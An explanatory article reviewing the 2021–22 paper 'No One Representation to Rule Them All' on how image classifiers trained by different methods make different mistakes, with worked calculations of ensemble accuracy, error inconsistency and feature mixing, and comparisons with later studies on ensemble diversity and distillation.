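# Raphael Gontijo Lopes on combining models trained by different methods

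## The question and how the paper measured it

*No One Representation to Rule Them All*, by Raphael Gontijo-Lopes, Yann Dauphin and Ekin Cubuk, who worked on the Brain team at Google Research, is a study of whether image classifiers that reach about the same accuracy by different kinds of training also make the same mistakes. They posted the paper in October 2021 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. They found that the more the training of two models differs, the less their mistakes coincide and the more accuracy one gains by averaging their outputs. In their main example, two models with accuracies of about 76% reach 83.4% together. They also argued that the features such models compute overlap, but that neither model's features contain everything in the other's.

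### Classifiers, features and ensembles

The experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them fine-grained, such as individual dog breeds. A model normally trains on 1.28 million labelled images. Its accuracy is the share of 50,000 images kept out of training for which its top-ranked class matches the label.

Most of a classifier network turns an image into a list of numbers called features (also known as a representation or embedding). A final linear step computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Because this step only adds up weighted features, it can only use information the features already contain. In linear evaluation, researchers test what that information is by keeping the network fixed, training a new linear classifier on its features, and measuring how well the classifier performs.

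In supervised training, every image has a class label, and training adjusts the network to score that class highest. Contrastive learning needs pairs of items that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, rather than class labels. The network learns to give matching items similar features and mismatched items dissimilar ones.

An ensemble averages the outputs of two or more models to make one prediction. If two models both classify an image correctly, their average does too. If both are wrong, the average is nearly always wrong, though it can occasionally favour a class that both ranked second. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from images that exactly one of the two classifies correctly, so combining models that make identical mistakes doesn't improve accuracy, however accurate they are.

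### What earlier work suggested

By 2020 there was a fair amount of evidence that accurate image classifiers make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found some of it in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, which studied why years of reusing the same ImageNet test images had not led researchers to overfit to them. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

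Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite that paper for a stronger claim, that accurate models rarely miss what weaker models get right, but the claim comes from a follow-up by Mania and Sra (2020), *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* They defined the "dominance probability" of a pair of models as the chance that the less accurate model is right on an image and the more accurate one is wrong. For the same 66 models, it was below 0.09 in every pair and below 0.05 in 76% of pairs, and it shrank as the gap in accuracy grew. A weak model can still correct a strong one even when this probability is small. If the stronger model is 80% accurate, a dominance probability of 0.05 means that the weaker one is right on a quarter of the images the stronger one gets wrong.

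Architecture did not seem to matter much either. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared networks with people on altered images such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, had trouble with the same images even more consistently than the people did.

Features appeared to follow the same pattern as predictions, improving as ImageNet accuracy rose. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. Linear evaluation of the networks' features gave accuracies that correlated almost perfectly with ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.99), and further training of the whole network on each new task gave r = 0.96. The first correlation held only because Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all the networks with matched settings. When they used publicly available versions, it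 was low and not statistically significant. Four training choices, including label smoothing and dropout (two common guards against overfitting), changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but their effect on transfer to other tasks was about as large as the difference between the worst and best networks. These results already suggested that training methodology can change features without changing accuracy much.

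The third belief concerned bootstrapping, an old way to make the members of an ensemble differ. Each member trains on a random resample of the data, which leaves out roughly a third of the distinct examples. This works well for decision trees, but Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that for deep networks it brings no benefit over simpler baselines, even after they adjusted for the smaller number of distinct examples. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues took this as one more reason why people might dismiss lower-accuracy models.

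They suspected a selection effect behind all three beliefs. Nearly all of the most accurate models had learned by supervision on ImageNet or very similar data, so their similarity might come from their shared training and have little to do with their accuracy.

### Why the test became possible in 2021

Checking this requires models that are about as accurate as the usual ones but have learned in a very different way. Before 2021 these were hard to find. Visual N-Grams, a 2017 system that learned from text found alongside images, reached only 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet when classifying from the class names, even though its training started from a network already trained on ImageNet. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten will make different mistakes from one that is right three times out of four, however they were trained, so we learn little about training from comparing them.

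Two systems changed this within weeks of each other. OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. Google's ALIGN, the subject of *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) by Jia, Yang and colleagues, used 1.8 billion. Both have one network for images and another for text, which produce feature lists of the same length. Training proceeds in large batches of pairs (32,768 at a time for CLIP). For image number i in a batch of N pairs, the quantity that training makes small is

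−log [ exp(x_i · y_i / σ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / σ) ]

Here x_i stands for the features of the image, y_i for those of its own caption, and y_j for those of each caption in the batch, with j running from 1 to N. The dot product measures how similar two feature lists are, and σ is a scaling factor that the model learns. The expression is close to zero only if the image is much more similar to its own caption than to all the others. A second term compares each caption with the images in the same way.

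A model trained like this can classify images without having seen any labelled examples of the task, which makes it a zero-shot classifier. Researchers put each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}", run the phrases through the text network, and pick the class whose phrase is most similar to the image. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, the same as the original ResNet-50, a widely used supervised network. ALIGN reached 76.4%.

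The datasets also differed from ImageNet and from each other. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues searched for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, largely words and names from the English Wikipedia. Jia and colleagues took alt-text, the descriptions attached to images on web pages, and filtered it only lightly.

### The models and the five categories

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained or collected 82 models. They fixed one of them, a ResNet-50, as the base and paired it with each of the others, so that every pair differs from the base in a known way. They chose ResNet-50 because it is the standard baseline for ImageNet. (They give its accuracy as 76.5% in some places and 76.2% in others, a difference of about 150 test images.) The pairs fall into five categories, in order of increasing difference in training methodology:

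| Category | What differs from the base | Example | Models in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random restart | Only the random start | A second ResNet-50 | 1 |
| Hyper-parameters | Settings such as learning rate, weight decay or dropout | ResNet-50 with dropout of 0.5 | 26 |
| Architecture | The design of the network | EfficientNet-B0; the vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 17 |
| Framework | The training objective, with ImageNet still the dataset | SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses images alone | 2 |
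| Dataset | The training data, and often the objective too | CLIP; ALIGN | 4 |

The categories are cumulative, since a new architecture usually needs new hyper-parameters, and a new dataset usually comes with the objective and architecture that work best on it. The ordering is therefore reasonable as a scale of overall difference, but it limits what one can learn about any single ingredient. Three of the four models in the dataset category were trained contrastively on images with text, so they changed both objective and data. The fourth, a small vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet, still used supervised learning. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the models whose mistakes differ most from the base model's tend to differ in both objective and data. The categories are also uneven in size, with 26 hyper-parameter variants but only two framework variants, so the average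 for framework is weak evidence.

The main comparison includes only the 50 models with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%. This excluded about half of the hyper-parameter runs, the worst of which had an accuracy of 27%. Without this restriction, a pair containing a much stronger model would produce a better ensemble than the base simply because of that model's accuracy. Two models of unequal accuracy must also differ on some images because one is right more often. Separate experiments use a handful of models outside the range, some much better and two much worse.

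Before they combined any models, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues calibrated each one by temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's class scores by one number, the temperature. This never changes which class the model ranks first, but it changes how much the model counts in an average. Suppose one model scores "cat" two points above "dog" and another scores "dog" three points above "cat". The average favours "dog" by half a point. If the second model is overconfident and has a temperature of 2, its lead shrinks to 1.5 points and the average favours "cat". In the main comparison, the temperatures ranged from 0.3, which sharpened the predictions of zero-shot ALIGN, to 1.7, which softened those of ViT-B/16. After calibration, an equally weighted average worked about as well as any other weighting they tried.

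Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe ensembling as "a tool for understanding" and were not trying to set an accuracy record. If averaging two models helps a lot, their mistakes must differ in a useful way.

### How to measure shared mistakes

The paper's main measure is error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models gets right. On these images, an ensemble can either correct one model's error or lose the other's correct answer. The conversion rate is the share of these images that the ensemble gets right, which happens when the correct model is confident enough to outweigh the other.

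The two numbers nearly determine an ensemble's accuracy. Write a1 and a2 for the accuracies of the two models, d for their error inconsistency and r for the conversion rate. Both models are right on a share (a1 + a2 − d)/2 of the images, and the ensemble adds r × d to that. Leaving aside the rare images that the ensemble gets right when neither member does, this gives

ensemble accuracy ≈ (a1 + a2)/2 + d × (r − 1/2)

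An ensemble therefore beats the average of its members only if it converts more than half of the images they disagree on. If two models each have 76% accuracy and the conversion rate is 70%, the ensemble reaches 78% with an error inconsistency of 10%, and 80% with an error inconsistency of 20%. With a conversion rate of 50%, it stays at 76% no matter how different the mistakes are. Whether the ensemble benefits from different mistakes depends on the models' confidence.

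Error inconsistency is the counterpart of a measure that Geirhos and colleagues had introduced a year earlier under the name of error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the observed agreement, the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. It is exactly one minus the error inconsistency. c_exp is the agreement one would expect by chance if the models made their mistakes independently:

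c_exp = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

The first product is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. We subtract c_exp because accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of the images, and two with 50% accuracy would agree on half. The denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance, so k is 1 when two models are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 when they overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative when they overlap less. Mania and colleagues reported an average observed agreement of 0.85 and an average expected agreement of 0.62 for their 66 models, which gives a k of roughly 0.6.

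Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues preferred error inconsistency because it relates directly to how much an ensemble can gain. It isn't corrected for chance, which would be a problem if accuracies varied widely but hardly matters within the 74–78% range. For a base model with 76% accuracy, the error inconsistency expected from an independent partner stays between about 35% and 38% across that range, so the two measures rank pairs in nearly the same order. Those percentages are also a useful benchmark for the word "uncorrelated", which the paper uses freely. An error inconsistency of 20% is high by the standards of earlier ImageNet models, but it corresponds to a k of about 0.45.

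Both measures depend only on whether a prediction is right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency therefore counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and that it ignores how confident the models are. With 1,000 classes, a model can be wrong in many ways, so two models may behave more differently than their error inconsistency suggests. The first limitation matters little for an ensemble's accuracy, because two different wrong answers rarely average out to the right one. Confidence matters much more, and the conversion rate captures its effect.

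## Combining the predictions of differently trained models

Averaging ResNet-50 with a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start raises accuracy from 76.2% to 77.3%. Averaging it instead with zero-shot ALIGN, which is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on its own, raises accuracy to 83.4%. The table gives these two pairs and four others from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the listed figures, assuming ResNet-50's accuracy is 76.2%, and do not appear in their tables. CLIP-S and CLIP-L are a smaller and a larger version of CLIP.

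| Partner of ResNet-50 | Partner's accuracy | Error inconsistency | Ensemble accuracy | Conversion rate (calculated) | Error consistency (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.31% | 63% | 0.77 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.9% | 11.4% | 78.65% | 69% | 0.68 |
| SimCLR | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.35% | 69% | 0.65 |
| CLIP-S, linear classifier | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.42% | 77% | 0.54 |
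| CLIP-L, zero-shot | 76.6% | 21.4% | 83.22% | 82% | 0.41 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.42% | 83% | 0.37 |

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

ResNet-50 and its restart are both right on (76.2 + 76.2 − 8.5)/2, or about 72%, of the images, and exactly one of them is right on 8.5%. Their ensemble is right on 77.3%, so it must gain 5.4 of those 8.5 points, a conversion rate of 63%. ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both right on only 64% of the images, almost 8 points fewer, but exactly one of them is right on 23%. Their ensemble gains 19 of those 23 points, a conversion rate of 83%.

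This calculation leaves out the images that the ensemble gets right although both models are wrong. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted 94 such images for the restart, 190 for an EfficientNet and 355 for CLIP-S. (The counts may not cover the whole test set, because they include only 7,154 images that both ResNet-50s miss, while the accuracies imply about 9,800.) Allowing for these images lowers the conversion rate from 63% to 61% for the restart and from 77% to 72% for CLIP-S. There is no count for ALIGN, but even 1,000 such images would leave its rate at 74%.

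The higher conversion rate matters more than the larger number of disagreements. If the ensemble with ALIGN converted only 63% of its disagreements, as the restart does, its accuracy would be 78.8%, which is 4.6 points lower. The difference comes from the models' confidence. When only one model is right, it is usually the more confident of the two, because each specialises in different kinds of image.

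The paper describes errors like these as "uncorrelated", which is too strong. ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both wrong on 12.7% of the images, more than twice the 5.8% one would expect if their errors were independent. Their error consistency of 0.37 is about half that of two restarts, but still well above zero.

### Which change in training matters

The average error inconsistency rises through the paper's five categories, from random restart to dataset, but the individual models fit this order less well.

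Changing the hyper-parameters has very little effect. All 26 variants disagree with the base model slightly more than the restart does, but 21 of them make a worse ensemble with it than the restart, mostly because they are less accurate. Changing the architecture has a larger effect. The 17 models in that category have error inconsistencies of 10.3% to 14.7%, and their ensembles with ResNet-50 have accuracies of 77.5% to 79.7%.

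The next step, training with a different objective on the same data, does not clearly increase the difference from ResNet-50. Only two models represent this step, SimCLR at 12.8% and a small vision transformer called DeiT-Tiny at 12.5%. Inception-V3 (12.7%) and ViT-B/16 (14.7%) differ from ResNet-50 about as much or more, although they changed only the architecture. Neither SimCLR nor DeiT-Tiny isolates the effect of the objective. DeiT-Tiny also has a different architecture from ResNet-50, and the paper lists SimCLR as fine-tuned, so its training also used class labels.

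Training on more data of the same kind doesn't seem to be enough to raise error inconsistency much. ViT-S/16, trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, has an error inconsistency of only 12.5%, lower than that of ViT-B/16, trained on ordinary ImageNet. Error inconsistency is much higher for CLIP and ALIGN, which differ from ResNet-50 in data, objective and architecture together. The two models with the highest error inconsistency are also zero-shot, meaning they weren't trained on ImageNet's labels.

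That last difference turns out to matter. The paper's appendix lists four networks both with and without training on ImageNet's labels. The fourth is BiT, which Google trained by supervision on JFT, its internal collection of labelled photographs. To test BiT without ImageNet labels, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues mapped JFT's classes onto ImageNet's. Assuming that each pair of entries is the same network, we can compare how far its mistakes overlap with ResNet-50's before and after it learns the labels:

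| Network | Accuracy without ImageNet labels | Error consistency with ResNet-50 | Accuracy with ImageNet labels | Error consistency with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 75.5% | 0.37 | 84.7% | 0.47 |
| CLIP-L | 76.6% | 0.41 | 85.0% | 0.48 |
| CLIP-S | 63.3% | 0.38 | 75.7% | 0.54 |
| BiT | 65.6% | 0.34 | 82.9% | 0.51 |

In all four cases, learning ImageNet's labels brings the mistakes closer to ResNet-50's. For ALIGN and the two CLIP models, this meant training only a new linear classifier on fixed features, so some of the difference between ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN comes from the final classification step rather than the features. BiT learned by ordinary supervision, but without ImageNet labels its mistakes overlap with ResNet-50's as little as ALIGN's do. This suggests that a contrastive objective isn't necessary for very different mistakes.

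These comparisons are rough. Error consistency can't reach 1 when two models differ in accuracy, which lowers the figures for CLIP-S and BiT without labels. The class mapping probably adds some errors too. ALIGN and CLIP-L are better evidence, because the overlap rose even though learning the labels moved their accuracy further from ResNet-50's.

Later studies have also had trouble separating causes. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares 64 vision models and notes that objective, data, architecture and size are often correlated across models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) identifies architecture family as the main source of correlated errors among models that answer questions about images, but models from one family usually share much of their training too. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (2025) comes closer to an experiment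 on data. It applies the categories and error inconsistency measure from Gontijo Lopes's paper to graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them. Giving the members different parts of the training data produced more error inconsistency than changing the architecture or hyper-parameters, and the ensembles gained more as error inconsistency rose. This supports data as a cause, though in a setting quite different from photographs.

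### Adding weaker models to stronger ones

So far the two models in each pair have been about equally accurate. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also asked whether a clearly weaker model can help a stronger one. They started with BiT fine-tuned on ImageNet (BiT-1k, 82.85% accurate) and added only models that were at most 77.44% accurate, at each step choosing the one that raised the ensemble's accuracy most. The final ensemble reached 86.66%, a gain of 3.8 points.

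They name no separate set of images for making these choices, so they probably chose on the same images they report accuracy on. This would make the result somewhat too high, because the best-scoring candidate does best partly by luck. But with 50,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 87% is about 0.15 points, so selection might account for a few tenths of a point, but not for 3.8.

A bigger qualification is that some of the weaker models are weak only in a narrow sense. The first one added to BiT-1k, zero-shot ALIGN, has an accuracy of 75.5% when it classifies from class names, but the same network reaches 84.7% with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, which is better than BiT-1k. The experiment shows that a model with a low score can hold useful information, but it is weaker evidence that a poor network can.

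Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues repeated the procedure starting from three other strong models, and the best first model to add was always one trained in a different way. CLIP-L and ALIGN, both used here with trained classifiers, gained most from supervised ImageNet models, and the supervised EfficientNet-B3 gained most from zero-shot ALIGN, rising from 80.9% to 84.9%. The 83.2% reported for BiT-1k with zero-shot ALIGN looks wrong, because the paper also lists BiT-1k with plain ResNet-50 at 84.28%, and a search for the best partner should have preferred ResNet-50 if it was among the candidates.

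The paper's own appendix also shows where this stops working. It pairs ResNet-50 with seven stronger models, and three of the ensembles are worse than the stronger model alone:

| Stronger model | Alone | With ResNet-50 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.89% | 80.98% | +0.09 |
| BiT-1k | 82.85% | 84.28% | +1.43 |
| ALIGN, linear classifier | 84.71% | 85.50% | +0.79 |
| CLIP-L, linear classifier | 85.04% | 85.36% | +0.32 |
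| ViT-H/14 | 88.31% | 87.48% | −0.83 |
| ViT-G/14 | 88.93% | 88.40% | −0.53 |
| MPL | 90.24% | 88.97% | −1.27 |

A weaker model can help a stronger one across a larger accuracy gap if the two were trained differently. EfficientNet-B3, which was trained on the same data as ResNet-50, is less than 5 points more accurate but gains almost nothing from being combined with it. ALIGN is 8.5 points more accurate than ResNet-50 and gains 0.8 points. But this benefit disappears once the stronger model's accuracy reaches somewhere between 85% and 88%.

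An ensemble beats its better member only if its conversion rate is higher than the share of disagreements that member gets right. MPL, a Google model that held the ImageNet record before ViT-G/14, is right and ResNet-50 wrong on 15.7% of the images, and the reverse is true on 1.7%. MPL is therefore right on 90% of the images they disagree on, while the ensemble converts only 83% of them. The ensemble of ResNet-50 and ALIGN gained 7 points with the same conversion rate because each model was right on about half of the disagreements.

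Equal weighting is partly to blame. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that equal weights worked about as well as any others, but they describe this test only for pairs with similar accuracies. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, studied pairs in which one image classifier is much larger than the other, and learned each model's weight from held-out images. With learned weights, the small model almost never did harm, and it consistently improved accuracy when it added at least 10% to the computation. With equal weights, the most unequal pairs did significantly worse than the large model alone. On one dataset, the learned weights favoured the large model by up to seven to one.

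So ResNet-50 may still have something to add to MPL, despite the drop. Learned weights could have prevented most of the drop by giving ResNet-50 very little influence. But the possible gain is small, since ResNet-50 corrects MPL on at most 1.7% of the images.

### Diverse members or stronger ones

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues could isolate the effect of different training by restricting their main comparison to models of similar accuracy. But someone building an ensemble usually has models of varying quality to choose from, and has to decide how much accuracy to give up for diversity. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) argue that it is generally better not to give up any.

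They measured performance by cross-entropy, a loss that is low when a model gives high probability to the correct class. The loss of an ensemble can be split exactly into two parts:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

Diversity here is the members' average loss minus the loss of the ensemble, which averages their probabilities. It is zero if all the members make identical predictions. One can therefore improve an ensemble either by making its members' predictions more different or by lowering their average loss.

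Abe and colleagues drew on 31 architectures for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 92 for ImageNet. They built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four models picked at random from the same band of performance. For comparison, they had 22 CIFAR-10 ensembles and 3 ImageNet ensembles whose members shared one architecture and training procedure. At a given level of member performance, the mixed ensembles were generally slightly better, which agrees with the findings of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. But the best ensembles had the strongest members and very little diversity, and moving to stronger members helped far more than mixing. The same pattern held on shifted versions of both datasets.

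The ImageNet data include only three uniform ensembles, so they provide little evidence about the exact benefit of mixing. Strong members are also less diverse partly for a mathematical reason. Since the ensemble's loss can't fall below zero, diversity can't exceed the members' average loss, and it has to shrink as that average approaches zero. Neither point affects the practical conclusion that stronger members made better ensembles.

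The case against diversity is stronger when training rewards it directly. In a separate set of 574 ensembles, Abe and colleagues changed the training objective to reward or penalise differences between the members. Rewarding differences improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks fell from 71.5% to 70.2% with the strongest reward. Their explanation is that large networks are confidently right about most images, and the reward changes those predictions as well as the mistakes. When all the members are already right and confident, disagreement can only make the average worse.

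Abe and colleagues exempt ensembles whose members were trained on different data, citing Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues as an example. This exception covers the largest gains that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues report. The best pair in their main comparison reaches 79.7% when ImageNet is the only training data, and 83.4% with ALIGN. Abe and colleagues' objection therefore applies well to mixing architectures and hyper-parameters, where the reported gains are modest, but much less to mixing models trained on different data.

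Even when two models are trained on different data, though, a single stronger model can do better than the combination. ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN together reach 83.4%, while ALIGN alone reaches 84.7% with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Combining ResNet-50 with this version of ALIGN gives 85.5%.

Diversity can appear to help or hurt an ensemble, depending largely on whether its members are equally good. In *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles* (2023), Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch of Intel Labs built all 364 possible three-model ensembles from 14 ImageNet models of varying accuracy. The more the members disagreed, the less the ensemble improved on its best member, and the members' average accuracy was a better guide to which ensembles would work. But a weak model disagrees with strong ones because it is wrong more often, so disagreement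 here partly measured weakness. When the researchers instead used 11 models of nearly equal accuracy, more disagreement went with larger gains, though the gains were tiny because the models were all variants of one network.

More recent research is consistent with this. *Exploring Synergistic Ensemble Learning* (2025) combined ImageNet models with different architectures and accuracies of around 80%, and its best groups of three gained about 2.4 points. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of image generators, found that increasing diversity alone was not enough to improve an ensemble, and that diversity helped most when the members were weak or specialised.

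Two medical studies from November 2026 found less benefit from ensembles, even though they included models with very different earlier training. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared six architectures, including MedSigLIP, a medical image-text model, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. All six were wrong on the same 3.25% of the test scans, and all six were right on most of the others. No ensemble was significantly more accurate than the best single model, though with accuracies around 95%, there were few errors left to correct.

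In the second study, *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It...?*, Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) compared five networks pre-trained on ImageNet with EVA-X-S, a small model pre-trained on chest X-rays. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it. EVA-X-S alone scored 0.828, while an ensemble of the other five, with ten times as many parameters, scored 0.814. Adding the five to EVA-X-S lowered its score to 0.822, and calibrating the models first did not remove the loss. Different pre-training data was not enough here to make the weaker models useful to the ensemble.

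But that result depended on how they fine-tuned EVA-X-S. With the settings they first chose for the ImageNet models, EVA-X-S scored only 0.798. The other five models combined then beat it by 0.017, and adding them to it raised the score by 0.019.

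## What each model is good at, and combining their features

ResNet-50 and CLIP-S combine well because when only one of them gets an image right, that one is usually more confident. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues then asked what kinds of images each network alone gets right, and whether the two networks compute different features.

### Which images each model handles best

They plotted every test image as a point, with one model's confidence on each axis, and used the point's angle, θ, to measure specialisation. On the diagonal, the two models are equally confident. The further a point lies to one side, the more one model dominates the average. They chose the angle over the difference in confidence because it better matches the threshold at which the more confident model's prediction wins.

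They made this plot for ResNet-50 paired with a restart, with an EfficientNet and with CLIP-S. (The text names EfficientNet-B3, which is almost 5 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but the appendix lists B0 for this analysis, so B3 is probably a mistake.) In the restart pair, neither model was noticeably more confident on the images that only it classified correctly. The EfficientNet pair showed some specialisation, and the CLIP-S pair showed by far the most.

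Sorting the images by class revealed a pattern only for CLIP-S, which was more confident and more often right than ResNet-50 on man-made things but did worse on nature. EfficientNet and ResNet-50 also specialised, but not in particular groups of classes.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from CLIP's training data, which OpenAI collected independently of ImageNet. They found a similar split between CLIP-S and SimCLR, which is also contrastive but learned from ImageNet's images, so the contrastive objective is an unlikely cause. The comparison doesn't prove that the data is responsible, because the two networks also differ in architecture and only CLIP-S learned from text.

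Using this split to weight the ensemble hardly helps. Giving ResNet-50 more weight on nature classes and CLIP-S more weight on man-made ones raised accuracy from 80.424% to 80.452%, or 14 more correct images out of 50,000. The gain is probably small because the more confident model already counts for more in the average.

### Mixing the features of two networks

Two networks could specialise like this even if they computed the same features, because their final classification steps might use them differently. To test the features themselves, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a random 25%, 50% or 75% of ResNet-50's features with features from another network. A 25/75 mix with CLIP-S has a quarter of ResNet-50's features and three quarters of CLIP-S's. No mix had more features than ResNet-50 alone, so the number of features could not explain any gain. They trained a linear classifier on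 each mix and compared it with classifiers trained on each network's full set.

The best mixes beat both full sets. The gain was larger when the networks' training differed more, and ResNet-50 with CLIP-S did best.

The mix of features beats either network's full set, so each network must have something useful that the other lacks. If CLIP-S's features contained everything useful in ResNet-50's, replacing some of them with ResNet-50's could only lose information, and the mix could at best match the full CLIP-S set. The same argument works with the networks swapped. The two networks presumably also share a good deal, because both classify about two thirds of the images correctly. The paper calls these features "overlapping (but not supersetting)".

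The argument has two weak points. CLIP-S might contain some of ResNet-50's information in a form that a linear classifier can't read. And mixing might help only because it cancels random errors, as averaging two restarts does. The better evidence is therefore that mixing in CLIP-S helped more than mixing in a restart.

A second experiment asked how few features are enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the features of both networks, ranked them by covariance as a measure of diversity, and added them in that order until a linear classifier reached 76% accuracy. They tested multiples of 256 and report averages for each category:

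| Partner of ResNet-50 | Features needed for 76% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Restart | 2,304 |
| Different hyper-parameters | 2,057 |
| Different architecture | 1,392 |
| Different dataset | 512 |

Gontijo Lopes and co-authors conclude that differently trained networks have more diverse features, which are easier to compress. But CLIP-S, the only partner for ResNet-50 that they name from the dataset category, reaches 75.67% with its features alone, so ResNet-50 may have added no more than a third of a percentage point to the combined result.

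The numbers also roughly follow how many features each partner has. ResNet-50 and its variants have 2,048, EfficientNet-B0 has 1,280, and CLIP-S probably has 512, judging by its zero-shot accuracy, which matches that of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The restart pair even needed more features than a single ResNet-50 to reach the same accuracy. So the experiment may mostly show that some networks have fewer features. Repeating it with each partner's features alone would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

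### Transfer to a different task

If two networks have learned different things, their combined features should also help on tasks other than ImageNet. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested this on Pascal VOC, where the task is to identify which of 20 kinds of object, such as vehicles, animals and household objects, appear in a photograph. The score is mean average precision, which is high when the model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

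Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used three networks, MPL, ViT-G/14 and CLIP-S. On a new task, the best pair scored 91.4%, against 90.7% for the best single network. MPL had the highest ImageNet accuracy, but it was neither the best single network on the new task nor part of the best combinations. They take this as a sign that diversity can predict performance on a new task better than accuracy does.

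A gain of 0.7 points on one task is limited evidence for that conclusion. The three networks form only three pairs, and all but one of them, ViT-G/14 with CLIP-S, include MPL. Each pair also had more features than either network alone, whereas the ImageNet experiment kept the number of features from growing.

### Why ordinary training misses some features

If useful features exist that ResNet-50 lacks, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues ask, why did stochastic gradient descent not find them? This standard training procedure adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its training loss. They suggest an answer from novelty search, a method that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2008. Novelty search rewards behaviour for being new rather than for getting closer to a goal. It sometimes reaches the goal sooner, because an objective "does not necessarily reward the stepping stones" on the way.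 Similarly, the networks with the most unusual mistakes were trained on objectives that don't directly maximise ImageNet accuracy.

This is only an analogy, and it doesn't fit BiT well. BiT was trained by ordinary supervised classification, but without ImageNet's labels, and its mistakes were as unusual as ALIGN's. A simpler explanation is that a network learns the features its training task requires, and training does little to make it learn others.

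Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) provide some controlled evidence for this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of networks on identical images of coloured shapes and digits but with different labels, so that one network might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The more the two tasks had in common, the more similar the networks' features became. In separate experiments, sharing more training data also made features more similar, and sharing both data and tasks had the strongest effect.

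### Moving the knowledge into one network

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues left open whether some objective could produce a single network with all of these features. One approach is to train the networks separately and then transfer what they have learned.

In *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how much knowledge there was to transfer between networks. They applied the method from Gontijo Lopes's paper to 466 random pairs of networks, all trained on ImageNet, and counted the images that one network got right and the other got wrong. On about 2% of the images, even a network up to 20 percentage points less accurate than its partner was right where the partner was wrong. These images were concentrated in a few classes, often related in meaning.

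Roth and colleagues compare the 2% with the 0.1% that random guessing would give, which is a weak baseline. Two ResNet-50s that differ only in their random initialization are each right on about 4% of the images while the other is wrong. Some of what Roth and colleagues call "complementary knowledge" may therefore be chance variation between training runs. The 2% also fits Mania and Sra's earlier finding that such cases are rare.

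To transfer the knowledge, they adapted distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Ordinary distillation tends to overwrite what an already trained student has learned. For each training image, the modified version uses either the other network or a frozen copy of the original student as the teacher, whichever gives the correct class a higher probability. Across 400 pairings on a tenth of ImageNet, the share in which the student improved at all rose from 32.5% to 92.5%.

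The improvements were small, though. On the full dataset, eight students gained between 0.15 and 0.65 points on average. Students gained somewhat more by learning from three teachers in turn. One gained 1.04 points this way, compared with 0.86 from its best single teacher.

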